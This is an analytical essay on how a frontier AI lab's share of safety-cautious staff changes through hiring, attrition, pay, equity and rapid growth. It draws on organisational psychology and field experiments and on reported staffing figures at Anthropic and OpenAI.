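Studies that test attraction separately give Schneider's theory little support. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere. Applicants' values resembled those of others in their line of work, but after allowing for that, Billsberry found no sign that they resembled those of the particular company they had applied to. People apparently applied because the company had a job in their occupation. Bretz and colleagues found slightly more support in a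 laboratory study, where students watched videos of two invented employers and accepted an offer from one. Students who chose the employer that rewarded individual performance had a stronger need for achievement than those who chose the other, but the two groups did not differ on any of the other 13 needs tested.

The result for utilities may not apply well to AI labs, since few people feel strongly about which water company they work for. A frontier lab's position on risk is well known, and applicants who care about it can easily take it into account. The result probably applies better to recruits who don't care much about the lab's position. If a lab needs five hundred salespeople, it will tend to get people with the values of salespeople, regardless of what its founders wrote about safety.

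*Selecting for fit* (Billsberry, 2004) examines hiring at the same utilities. Among 412 applicants, those whose values resembled their future colleagues' did better in the selection process, but the effect was small and appeared only where applicants and selectors had met face to face. Matching the company's values, as its top managers described them, made no difference. This counts against the idea that a mission statement controls who gets hired. The interviewers seem to matter more, and in a growing company many of them are recent hires.

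Billsberry reports a 1991 study of attrition by Susan Jackson and colleagues, which covered 93 top management teams in American banks. Executives were more likely to leave the more they differed from the rest of their team, though the differences were demographic ones, such as age, education and career history, rather than psychological. Such departures should eventually leave senior managers closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior ones, but another 1991 study, of 344 managers in four British organisations, found that they were no closer.

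Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, used a more direct test. If misfits leave, long-serving employees should be more alike than recent recruits. Denton gave the Myers-Briggs questionnaire to 87 women who managed shops for the same bookseller. Long-serving managers were more alike on three of the four scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On extraversion, they varied more. Denton also compared 15 of the company's districts. Where managers had served longer, they were significantly more alike on one scale and significantly less alike on extraversion.

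With so few people, Denton could easily have missed a real effect, so this is weak evidence against the theory. But Denton's explanation for the extraversion result is still useful. A bookshop manager can succeed with or without being outgoing, and people have no reason to leave over a trait that doesn't affect their success. Caution may not affect success in some jobs at a lab either. An engineer who maintains the billing system might work there happily for years, whether deeply worried about AI or not worried at all.

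The largest study to separate the stages, *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), covers occupations rather than companies. It used a German survey that followed thousands of workers between 2005 and 2017, and measured how far apart any two people were on 15 personality questions, on a scale from 0 to 90. People with similar personalities tended to join similar occupations, and people who differed from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. But personality, age and gender together explained only 0.2% to 0.3% of the variation in how similar the occupations were that people joined. Two people who both stayed in the same occupation from 2005 to 2009 started 22.85 points apart on average, compared with 22.90 points for somebody who stayed and somebody who left. In the period with the biggest gap, 2013 to 2017, the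 figures were 22.48 and 22.83.

Rossetti and colleagues call the effects small. A difference of a twentieth of a point on a 90-point scale was statistically significant because they compared more than a million pairs of people. Their study also can't show what happens when people move between employers, because a programmer who leaves an AI lab to program for a bank stays in the same occupation.

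Occupation may account for some of the personality similarity that earlier researchers attributed to companies. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations and found that personalities were similar within organisations and within occupations. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers who don't record occupations may mistake a conflict between, for example, engineers and salespeople for a conflict between personalities.

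### Personality is not caution

These researchers measured personality traits, needs or general values, but not willingness to put other people at risk. Someone can be introverted, agreeable and conscientious and still think that a competitor's launch date justifies skipping a test. Two of the questionnaires came fairly close. Bretz and colleagues tested for a need for "harm avoidance", on which the students who chose different employers did not differ. Giberson's ten values included "security", on which leaders and staff correlated at 0.26. But someone who avoids danger to themselves may still accept it for strangers, and someone who values security may mean financial security, such as a pension.

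Sorting by caution could be stronger than sorting by personality. In Giberson's study, the organisations differed on all ten values but on only three of the five personality traits, and caution about AI is more like a value than a trait. Caution is also closely related to what labs publicly disagree about. An applicant can read a lab's promises about testing but can't look up how extraverted its staff are. But interviewers can't select for caution if they never ask about it, and candidates who want the job can work out what interviewers like to hear.

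Judging by the studies, the attraction-selection-attrition cycle probably exists but is usually weak. Even a weak cycle can change a workforce over enough time, and a company that hires enough new people can change quickly without it. Simple arithmetic shows which matters more.

### A lab that doubles in a year

Divide the staff of a lab into cautious people and others. Let $s$ be the cautious share of the staff now. Over the next year a fraction $a$ of the cautious staff leave, along with a fraction $b$ of the others. The lab grows by a fraction $g$, and a share $h$ of the people it hires are cautious. It must hire enough people both to grow and to replace those who left, so its hires per current employee are

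$$H = g + sa + (1-s)b$$

Next year's cautious share is the cautious people who stayed plus the cautious people who joined, divided by the new size of the lab:

$$s' = \frac{s(1-a) + hH}{1+g}$$

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 600 of them cautious. In one year, 20% of the cautious staff and 10% of the others leave, the lab doubles in size, and one in five new recruits is cautious. (These rates are invented.) The lab loses 120 cautious employees and 40 others, which leaves 840 people. To reach 2,000, it hires 1,160, of whom 232 are cautious. It now has 712 cautious employees, so their share has fallen from 60% to 35.6%.

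Cautious people left at twice the rate of everyone else, but that difference accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of the fall of more than 24 in their share. If both groups had left at the same rate of 16%, the lab would have lost the same 160 people in total, and the cautious share would have been 36.8%. If nobody had left, the share would still have dropped to 40%.

| What happens while the lab doubles in size | Cautious share after a year |
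|---|---|
| Nobody leaves; 20% of hires are cautious | 40.0% |
| 16% of each group leave; 20% of hires are cautious | 36.8% |
| 20% of cautious staff and 10% of others leave; 20% of hires are cautious | 35.6% |
| 40% of cautious staff and 10% of others leave; 20% of hires are cautious | 30.8% |
| 20% of cautious staff and 10% of others leave; 60% of hires are cautious | 58.8% |

Nearly all of the fall in the cautious share comes from dilution by new hires. If 40% of the cautious staff left in a single year, which would look like a collapse from outside, the share would still end up less than five points lower than in the original example. Changing who joins has a far larger effect. If 60% of the recruits had been cautious, the unequal departures would have lowered the share by about one point, and the lab could have kept it at exactly 60% by raising the cautious share of hires to 62%.

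A lab can double every year and stay just as cautious, provided that its recruits are about as cautious as its staff. The gap between $s$ and $h$ matters, rather than growth alone, and Billsberry's finding about applicants suggests where such a gap might come from. If people choose a type of work more than a company, the cautious share of hires will depend heavily on which jobs the lab is filling. If a lab moves from hiring researchers to hiring sales and support staff, $h$ could fall even though the lab hasn't lowered its standards for any job.

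The number of cautious people in the example rose from 600 to 712, but they went from a majority of the staff to a minority. A spokesperson could still truthfully say that the lab employed more people who care about safety than ever before.

Schneider's own test would also miss the change. The theory predicts that staff will become more alike, which would show up as a lower variance. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the variance is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of staff who have it. This is 0.24 when 60% of the staff are cautious and 0.23 when 35.6% are. A researcher looking for growing similarity would find almost no change, even though cautious staff had gone from a majority to a minority.

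### A lab that stops growing

Unequal departures matter much more in a lab that has stopped growing. When $g$ is zero, the lab hires only to replace people who leave, and the share settles down once the cautious people who join each year equal the cautious people who go, so that $sa = hH$. For everyone else, $(1-s)b = (1-h)H$. Dividing one equation by the other gives the long-run odds of cautious to other staff:

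$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

If one recruit in five is cautious, the ratio of cautious to other recruits is 1 to 4. If cautious people also leave twice as fast as others, the ratio among staff eventually becomes 1 to 8, so 11% of staff are cautious. With equal departure rates, 20% would be. The difference in departure rates therefore eventually removes nearly half the cautious staff this lab would otherwise have, whereas the same difference lowered the cautious share at the doubling lab by about one percentage point.

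The share falls gradually from 60% to 29% after five years and 18% after ten, compared with 37% and 27% if both groups leave at 16% a year.

If the lab grows at a steady rate, the last factor in the calculation becomes $(g+b)/(g+a)$, which gets closer to 1 as growth speeds up. At 100% growth a year it is 1.1/1.2, and the cautious share approaches 18.6%, not far below the 20% among recruits. The change is quick, with the share reaching about 21% after three years. Differences in departure rates have more time to accumulate when a lab grows slowly, so a fast-growing lab ends up more like the people it hires.

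This is a reason to be careful with the weak effects in the personality studies. If caution worked the same way, the tiny difference Rossetti and colleagues found between leavers and stayers would hardly matter in a company that doubles every year, and it would matter little even in one that never grew. If cautious people left a company of constant size 10% faster than others, say at 11% a year instead of 10%, their long-run share of the staff would be 18.5% instead of 20%. For departures alone to ruin a lab's culture, the difference would have to be much larger than psychologists usually find.

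### When hiring depends on who is already there

The formula holds $h$, $a$ and $b$ fixed, so it leaves out the feedback in Schneider's cycle, in which current staff influence who gets hired and who feels out of place.

In an extreme version, panels of three randomly chosen employees do all the hiring, and each panel hires whichever kind of person most of its members are. When 60% of the staff are cautious, cautious people have a majority on about 65% of panels, so the share of cautious people is slightly higher among recruits than among staff, which sustains the cautious majority. Then the lab has to hire quickly for a year, and only a fifth of the recruits are cautious. The cautious share of the staff drops to 35.6%, and cautious people now have a majority on only 29% of panels. When the panels resume hiring, the cautious share keeps falling, and the lab would need a deliberate effort to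 get it back above half.

Real interview panels favor people like themselves much less strongly than this. In Billsberry's data, similarity to future colleagues had only a small effect on which candidates got through, and most interviewers care more about whether a candidate can do the job. With a weak preference, the share of cautious people among hires would mostly follow their share among applicants, and the lab would have neither the early protection nor the later trap.

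### Seniority, vetoes and changed minds

Counting heads gives an intern the same weight as the person who approves launches. Suppose that 50 of the lab's 1,000 employees make the important decisions, that 30 of them are cautious, and that this group stays at 50 while the rest of the staff doubles every year. Because the senior group doesn't grow, unequal departures change its makeup far more than they change the whole lab's. Even if the lab fills every senior vacancy by promotion and 60% of those it promotes are cautious, the cautious share of the group will drift from 60% towards 43% if cautious leaders leave twice as fast as the others. A few senior resignations at such a lab could therefore matter more than a hundred junior ones.

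Seniority can also slow the change. In a lab with cautious founders, early employees tend to be the cautious ones, and they are the obvious candidates for promotion. For some years, such a lab could have cautious leaders and a workforce that no longer resembles them. According to In-Sue Oh, quoted by the Fox School of Business, people with personalities similar to their managers' have a better chance of promotion, which would make this mismatch last longer.

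How much a fall in the cautious share of staff weakens a lab's launch reviews depends on who can block a launch. If five randomly chosen employees review a launch that only the cautious members oppose, a majority vote blocks it 68% of the time when cautious people are 60% of the staff, but only 24% of the time when they are 35.6%. If any single member can block the launch, the chance of a block falls only from 99% to 89%. A veto that belongs to one named person is more fragile, because that person's resignation can remove the safeguard entirely while hardly changing the cautious share of a 1,000-person lab.

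People also change their minds, which the two-group model rules out. If one in ten of the 480 cautious employees who stayed through the year of doubling stopped being cautious, the share would fall to 33.2% instead of 35.6%. That 2.4-point difference is twice the effect of the unequal departures, and it requires no resignations. But if a quarter of the 928 recruits who arrived without much caution picked it up from their colleagues, the share would be 47%. An anonymous staff survey would measure the new share in either case, but it would not show whether people had changed their minds or been replaced.

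## Pay and who is drawn to the work

If a growing lab's caution depends mostly on whom it hires, high pay could reduce that caution. Labs compete for staff with money, and many people believe that money attracts the wrong staff.

That belief rests on three assumptions. The first is that people who care more about a lab's mission will work there for less, so raising pay mostly brings in people who care less, because the others would have come anyway. The second is that the lab's interviewers can't tell the two kinds apart, or don't try. The third is that people who care less about the mission are also less willing to delay a launch over a risk.

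The assumption about launches gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Someone who joins a lab because AI might cure a parent's disease would take a pay cut for the mission but may resent every extra week of testing. Economists have run experiments on how pay affects the honesty and public spirit of recruits, but nobody seems to have tested how it affects their caution about AI.

### Why a mission is worth money

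*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) gives the standard account of why people who share a mission accept lower pay. In its model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails, and success is worth $\pi$ to the employer. The worker chooses an effort $e$, which is also the probability of success and costs the worker $e^2/2$. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus $b$ for success. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction worth $\theta$ from success. Success is therefore worth $b+\theta$ to that worker, who chooses $e = b+\theta$.

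The employer keeps $\pi - b$ from a success, so it picks the bonus that maximises $(\pi-b)(b+\theta)$. If the worker has no good alternative job, the best bonus is

$$b = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2}$$

or nothing at all if the worker values success more than the employer does. Suppose that success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. A worker with $\theta = 0.2$ gets a bonus of only 0.2 and makes an effort of 0.4. The employer pays less and gets more.

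When other employers want the same worker, their offers determine the bonus, but a motivated worker still accepts $\theta$ less than an unmotivated one would. So if Meta doubles its offers to researchers, a lab with a strong mission has to raise pay too, even for people who would much rather work there. High pay alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a lab's staff care about its mission.

In this model, higher pay doesn't drive motivated people away, because they like money too. It can only attract people who would otherwise have stayed away, which again dilutes the motivated group. This dilution does no harm in the model because Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see exactly how motivated each worker is. The worry about AI labs assumes that employers can't see this or have stopped looking.

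### Paying people to do something wrong

Some people think that working at a frontier lab is wrong, and the theory for them is a mirror image. A job that people consider immoral has to pay extra, and the workers who mind least will take it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested both predictions. (This is Florian Schneider, not Benjamin Schneider of the attraction-selection-attrition cycle.)

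They first asked students in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with wages. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more, after controlling for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties. The researchers had chosen those industries themselves, so they repeated the comparison with industries picked by assistants who didn't know the hypothesis. The premium was then 7.4% or 9.1%, depending on who did the rating. Weapons makers and lenders may differ from other employers in ways that these controls miss, so the comparison can't show that immorality causes the higher pay.

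In the first laboratory experiment, 240 participants first played a game in which they could lie about the roll of a die to earn more, at the possible expense of another participant and of malaria treatment for children. About 27% lied for gain. Participants then spent 15 rounds bidding for work as an adviser by naming the lowest wage they would accept. In some markets the job was to give a client honest advice, and in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would cost the client money and take a malaria treatment away from a child.

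Nearly everyone bid for the honest work. The liars bid for the harmful work 91% of the time and the others 62%, although anyone could ask for up to 50 Swiss francs a round. Liars were about 27 percentage points more likely to be hired. Wages for the honest job settled near 2.90 francs. The harmful job paid roughly 1.50 to 3 francs more, and the gap did not close with practice.

A second experiment, with 354 participants, comes closer to the choice a cautious person faces when an AI lab offers a job. Cautious people often justify joining by saying that the lab will build its models anyway and that they can make it safer from inside. Florian Schneider and colleagues built a market in which both claims were true. The harmful job involved sending a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computerized workers filled any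 job that people refused and always moved the larger amount. A human worker could pay 0.20 francs to move less, so anyone who cared only about results should have wanted the job.

Even so, honest participants bid for the job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for liars, and asked for higher wages when they did. Liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up in the job. This suggests that a lab with a bad reputation will lose some applicants who could have improved it, though it need not lose all of them, since most honest participants did bid.

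The researchers also found something they had not predicted. Workers in the harmful job paid to do the decent thing 34% of the time. In a parallel market, where the job moved donations towards the gun safety charity and workers could pay to move more, they did so only 17% of the time. When the researchers controlled for wages, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant, so the harmful job's higher pay may be part of the reason. People may also have wanted to make up for having taken such a job. Higher pay went with less scrupulous recruits but also, apparently, with more generous behaviour once they were hired.

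### Three recruitment drives

Laboratory markets last an hour or two and involve small sums. Three field experiments used real jobs in public service, and their results conflict on whether better terms attract less public-spirited people.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial incentives as signals*, found that they do. BRAC, a large charity, was recruiting women in Ugandan villages as health promoters, who visit households and provide basic health services. Promoters receive no salary but sell goods such as soap, salt and oil at a margin, so some earn much more than others. Candidates heard the highest, average or lowest earnings among promoters, depending on the group to which their village was randomly assigned. All three figures were true, and the job was the same everywhere.

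The villages that heard the highest figure produced 36% more applicants, but the mix of applicants changed. Deserranno (2020) adds in *Essays in development* that women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply as in the low-pay villages, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to apply. If seven in ten applicants at low pay had been volunteers (an invented figure that roughly fits the overall rise in applications), the two changes together would have cut the volunteers' share to about one in three.

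BRAC then chose one woman per village, and its guidelines favoured candidates who cared about the community. This recovered only part of the loss. The women it hired in high-pay villages were 32% less likely to have volunteered, and they gave 55% less when Deserranno let them donate privately to a health charity. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some were presumably disappointed by their earnings, but the difference in quitting shrank by 40% after allowing for how public-spirited the women were.

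*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) found no sign that higher pay put off motivated people when Mexico's government sought to hire 350 development agents for poor and often violent areas. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 recruitment sites were randomly assigned to advertise 5,000 pesos a month and 41 to advertise 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam. Those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test and 0.09 higher on a scale of public service motivation, and had earned 22% more in their last job. Higher pay also raised the acceptance rate for job offers from 43% to 58%.

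The motivation score is somewhat suspect because people answered the questions while applying for the job. Anyone who wants a public service job can guess how to answer a question about compassion, and people may have tried harder to give the right answers for 5,000 pesos than for 3,750. Deserranno's donation measure is harder to fake because donating cost the women real money.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) went further than either of these studies and also measured whether the recruits improved people's health. Zambia's government was hiring community health workers. In half of the 48 participating districts, posters advertised the job as a way to "boost your career", with a path to becoming a nurse or a doctor. In the other half, they appealed to people who wanted to serve their community. All the recruits then trained together for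 a year and learned of the same career prospects, so any later difference between the two groups should reflect who had joined rather than what the job offered.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. The 1,585 people who came to interview averaged 2.34 on a scale of concern for the community in the career districts and 2.51 in the others, a gap that could be due to chance. There was no gap among the applicants with the best exam results, whom the selection panels mostly chose. The career recruits made 29% more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

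### What the pay signals, and who does the choosing

Deserranno attributes the disagreement to how much candidates already knew about the employer and the job. In Mexico and Zambia, the employer was the government and the job was an ordinary salaried one, so candidates learned nothing new about the work from better terms. In Uganda, candidates were unfamiliar with both BRAC and the job, which combined health visits with selling. In a separate experiment with about 6,800 people, those who heard the highest earnings figure were 17% more likely to think that promoters did the job for money. They also expected to spend more of their time selling, but didn't expect longer hours or harder work. The women who cared most about health apparently stayed away because they thought it was a sales job.

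A frontier lab is more like BRAC than a ministry in this respect, because its staff both do safety research and sell products, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of each a job involves. An offer of several million dollars may suggest to a cautious applicant that selling matters more. This signal should be weaker for researchers who can ask friends at the lab.

Ashraf and colleagues offer another explanation, which depends on what able people could earn elsewhere. Leaving out the cost of applying and the risk of rejection, their reasoning is that somebody of ability $a$ will want the job if

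$$w + s > V(a)$$

where $w$ is the pay, $s$ is the value that person puts on helping others, and $V(a)$ is what they could earn in another job. Suppose that pay is 3 and that the most public-spirited people have an $s$ of 2. The ablest applicant is then somebody who could earn just under 5 elsewhere, and only a very public-spirited person would give that up. If pay rises to 4, the ablest applicant could earn nearly 6 elsewhere and must still have an $s$ close to 2. Some less able and less caring people apply as well, but an employer who picks the ablest won't hire them. The Zambian panels gave a lot of weight to exam results and not much to concern for others, and this was enough.

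This protection disappears once the employer pays more than anyone else. If $w$ is above $V(a)$ even for the most able person, that person will apply even if $s$ is zero, so hiring the most able applicant no longer selects for people who care. Frontier labs are close to this position. Few other employers can match what they pay a top researcher, so the best alternative to a job at one lab is usually a job at another. The argument can still apply between labs, because a researcher who turns down a larger offer from Meta to join Anthropic has shown that they care about something besides money. A lab that always matches the highest offer would not learn this about the people it hires.

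All the experiments also tested pay differences far smaller than those possible at the labs. In the Mexican experiment, wages differed by a third, while packages at the labs can differ by a factor of a hundred. The experiments can therefore support the mechanisms, but they are not enough to estimate the size of the effect at the labs.

### What the labs pay

Competition for researchers became extreme in 2025. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that some companies offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta reportedly offered a few people packages worth billions, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Meta may have had to pay extra because of its reputation, as Florian Schneider and colleagues' results would suggest. But it was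 also behind its rivals and had a lot of cash, which would explain the offers just as well.

Ordinary employees also did well. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Such awards usually vest, meaning that employees earn the shares in instalments by staying at the company, often over four years. Competition has shortened the wait. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring new employees to stay six months before their first shares vested, and Kahn and Goldman write that researchers at Google and Meta could sometimes turn shares into cash within months.

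Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs have arranged sales to outside investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

Smaller labs have struggled to keep up. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, had raised about $2 billion, but three members of its founding team left for OpenAI in one week of January 2026. At least two more departures were then reported. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that these moves "have more to do with money than otherwise", though the start-up also had less computing power and no clear product plan. If founders will move for money, a lab can't count on loyalty to keep its early employees.

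Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its staff richer than almost any workforce before them. The shares were offered at $83. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Their combined stake was worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*.

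Employees' wealth varies widely around that average. Cameron quotes estimates that up to 2,800 employees are worth more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, counts at least 400 above $100 million. Nearly everyone at the company became a millionaire on paper.

### Applying, leaving and owning shares

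This money can affect a lab's caution by changing who applies, who can afford to leave, and how much a careful decision costs the people who make it. People who complain about "the money" often confuse these three effects.

The experiments are about applicants, and for them Anthropic's early pay and its present pay are quite different offers. An engineer who joined when the company was small took shares that might have become worthless, and could probably have earned more cash at Google. Caring about the mission would have made that choice easier, and so would a tolerance for risk. Someone who joins in December 2026 gets shares in a company that everyone knows is valuable. The offer now appeals to people who want a large and fairly safe income, and there are many more of them.

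Vesting at first discourages employees from leaving, then makes it easier for them to go. An employee who comes to think the lab is reckless halfway through earning $8 million of shares over four years would forfeit $4 million by resigning. Two years later, the employee owns all the shares, can sell them once the lock-up that follows a listing has ended, and would lose only future pay by resigning. A lab may therefore keep unhappy, cautious staff for years and then lose many of them in a short time. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms further discouraged staff from leaving by putting even vested shares at risk for people who criticised the company.

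Wealth gives everyone the same freedom to leave, though. People who came only for the money have even less reason to stay once they have it, and each such departure raises the cautious share of the staff. Which group leaves faster is an open question, since a programmer who finds the work exciting and has never worried about AI may stay even after making $40 million.

Owning shares can change how employees act even if the staff stay the same. Suppose delaying a launch by three months would lower Anthropic's share price by 2%. At the offer price, the average employee would lose about $900,000. That loss might make an employee less willing to delay a launch, even if their beliefs about AI had not changed.

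Owning shares also gives employees a reason to prevent accidents that would make investors sell, but not harm to strangers that would never be traced to the lab, or harm that would come after the employees have sold their own shares.

Giving the money away weakens these incentives less than one might expect. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* that some employees are considering donations worth millions. A founder who plans to spend a fortune on malaria nets has no selfish reason to fear a fall in the share price, but a lower price would still mean fewer nets. A sincere donor could find that a more respectable reason to launch on time than personal gain.

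### Researchers who can afford to object

High pay may also make a lab more careful, because the people who receive it are hard to replace. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers with "enormous leverage over their employers", who openly criticise company strategy and have helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If that is right, a lab that cut its testing to win customers sooner might lose the people it needs to build the next model.

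Wealth helps these researchers, but most of their leverage comes from being hard to replace. If a support engineer and one of the world's twenty leading experts on a new training method each had $30 million and threatened to resign over a rushed launch, both could afford to leave. The company could replace the engineer within a month, but it might postpone the launch to keep the expert. The people who received very large pay packages in 2025 are therefore probably the ones whose objections count most, though they may not have any.

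That last condition matters because a scarce researcher can use the same leverage to get more computing power, a bigger team or an earlier release. The Thinking Machines researchers were also scarce, and according to their former colleague, they mostly used their leverage to get more money. High pay gives cautious researchers a stronger voice only if the lab has hired some, and the Ugandan experiment suggests that very high pay can make them harder to recruit. Both effects could persist for a long time at a lab whose senior researchers joined when pay was modest and whose recent recruits joined after it had become very high.

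On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a signal about how much dissent the company will tolerate. A recent hire whose shares are mostly unvested has a good deal more to fear from that than a famous researcher with vested shares and several job offers.

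## Hiring for speed and rapid growth

Pay affects who applies to a lab. A lab in a hurry may also spend less time choosing among applicants and training the people it hires, which can change its workforce even if the applicants stay the same.

Hiring for speed means filling jobs too fast to judge what recruits value, train them properly, or wait for people who have done slow, careful work. Someone who has run drug trials has had to wait years for results on a promising product, while a recruit from a start-up may have released new software every week.

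A lab hires for speed when, for example, it takes on two safety testers over a weekend because a model is due out on Monday. Hiring commercial staff doesn't necessarily count, since a lab might take six months to choose a head of sales. Nor does hiring many people, if the lab has enough good interviewers to spend weeks on each one.

Financial pressure encourages fast hiring because each unfilled job seems to mean lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is an average, and one more recruit would rarely bring in nearly as much. Still, such a high figure makes it harder for a manager to justify taking three more months to find the right person.

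### What more interviews buy

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of applicants are cautious, and that an interview about values gives the right answer with probability $p$ for cautious and other applicants alike. If a lab hires only people who pass $n$ such interviews, the cautious share of its recruits is

$$h = \frac{q\,p^n}{q\,p^n + (1-q)(1-p)^n}$$

With invented values of 20% for $q$ and 70% for $p$, filling 100 jobs looks like this:

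| Interviews each recruit must pass | Cautious recruits out of 100 | Total interviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 263 |
| 2 | 58 | 812 |
| 3 | 76 | 1,718 |

Requiring three interviews instead of one doubles the number of cautious recruits but takes more than six times as many interviews. The lab also mistakenly turns away two-thirds of its cautious applicants. A lab with a launch in two months might sensibly stop at one interview, especially if the managers who need staff also conduct the interviews.

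The calculation treats each interview as an independent test, which overstates how much extra interviews help. A candidate with a well-rehearsed story about caring for humanity will probably convince the second and third interviewers as well as the first. It would be harder to fool a lab that talked to the candidate's former colleagues or worked with the candidate for a month, but both checks are slow.

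### How fast the labs have grown

Anthropic began in 2021 with seven founders, all from OpenAI. Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research site, reports that Anthropic had 1,097 staff in 2025, up 471% since 2022, which implies about 190 in 2022. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and had then slowed its hiring to maintain quality.

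The slowdown did not last. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cites the company's listing document. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of 2,500, but the article ran in February and again in June, so the count could date from either month.

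OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when more than 700 of them signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in mid-2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the staff had grown from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in one year. After that year, French-Owen was among the longest-serving 30% of employees. OpenAI has not published a listing document, so outsiders have no later count of its staff as reliable as Anthropic's.

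| Date | Lab | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | about 190 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | about 770 |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI | just over 1,000 |
| End of 2024 | Anthropic | about 940 |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI | more than 3,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | about 2,500 |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | about 5,300 |

At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had therefore joined within the previous 21 months. Even if all 940 earlier employees were cautious and none has left, they make up only 18% of the staff. Whether Anthropic is still a mostly cautious company depends on the other 4,360 or more, and the totals don't show how many of them do research, sell software or run payroll.

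The sources of recruits have changed too. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good it can and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. By late 2024, Amodei said Anthropic was focusing on senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. Learning fast is useful in a company with little time for training, but it has no obvious connection with caution.

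### How Anthropic screens for values

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role in the winter of 2022–23, when the company was still small enough for a founder to help recruit junior staff. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that the interviews went well but a two-month contract at OpenAI looked more appealing. A co-founder then took Vendrov aside for a long, casual talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov argued that the government would act far too late, and the co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were already watching closely. Vendrov now sees that as the moment of deciding to join.

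A recruiter also asked whether Vendrov would like to pledge two-thirds of any equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had. Like the donations in Deserranno's Ugandan experiment, a pledge costs money, so it is harder to fake than saying you care about safety, unless candidates suspect they won't be hired if they refuse. Vendrov wrote from memory and warns that the account covers one person's experience over a few months, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic asked every candidate.

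The founders' conversation with each new hire would be hard to keep up. From the end of 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic added about 48 people a week, not counting replacements for those who left. If each new employee spent an hour with one of the seven co-founders, each co-founder would need to set aside about seven hours a week. That would rise to about 21 hours if they also met two unsuccessful candidates for every successful one.

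Amodei now relies more on methods that work for any number of people. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a third, or perhaps 40%, of the job was making sure the culture was good. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, this includes speaking to the whole company for about an hour every two weeks from a three- or four-page document, and answering employees' questions in writing. By this account, Amodei can be frank in these talks because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

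A talk can teach 5,000 people what the chief executive thinks as easily as it can teach 300. But new employees also learn from the colleagues they work with. If those colleagues are also recent hires, they may never have seen how a careful team handles a test that runs late.

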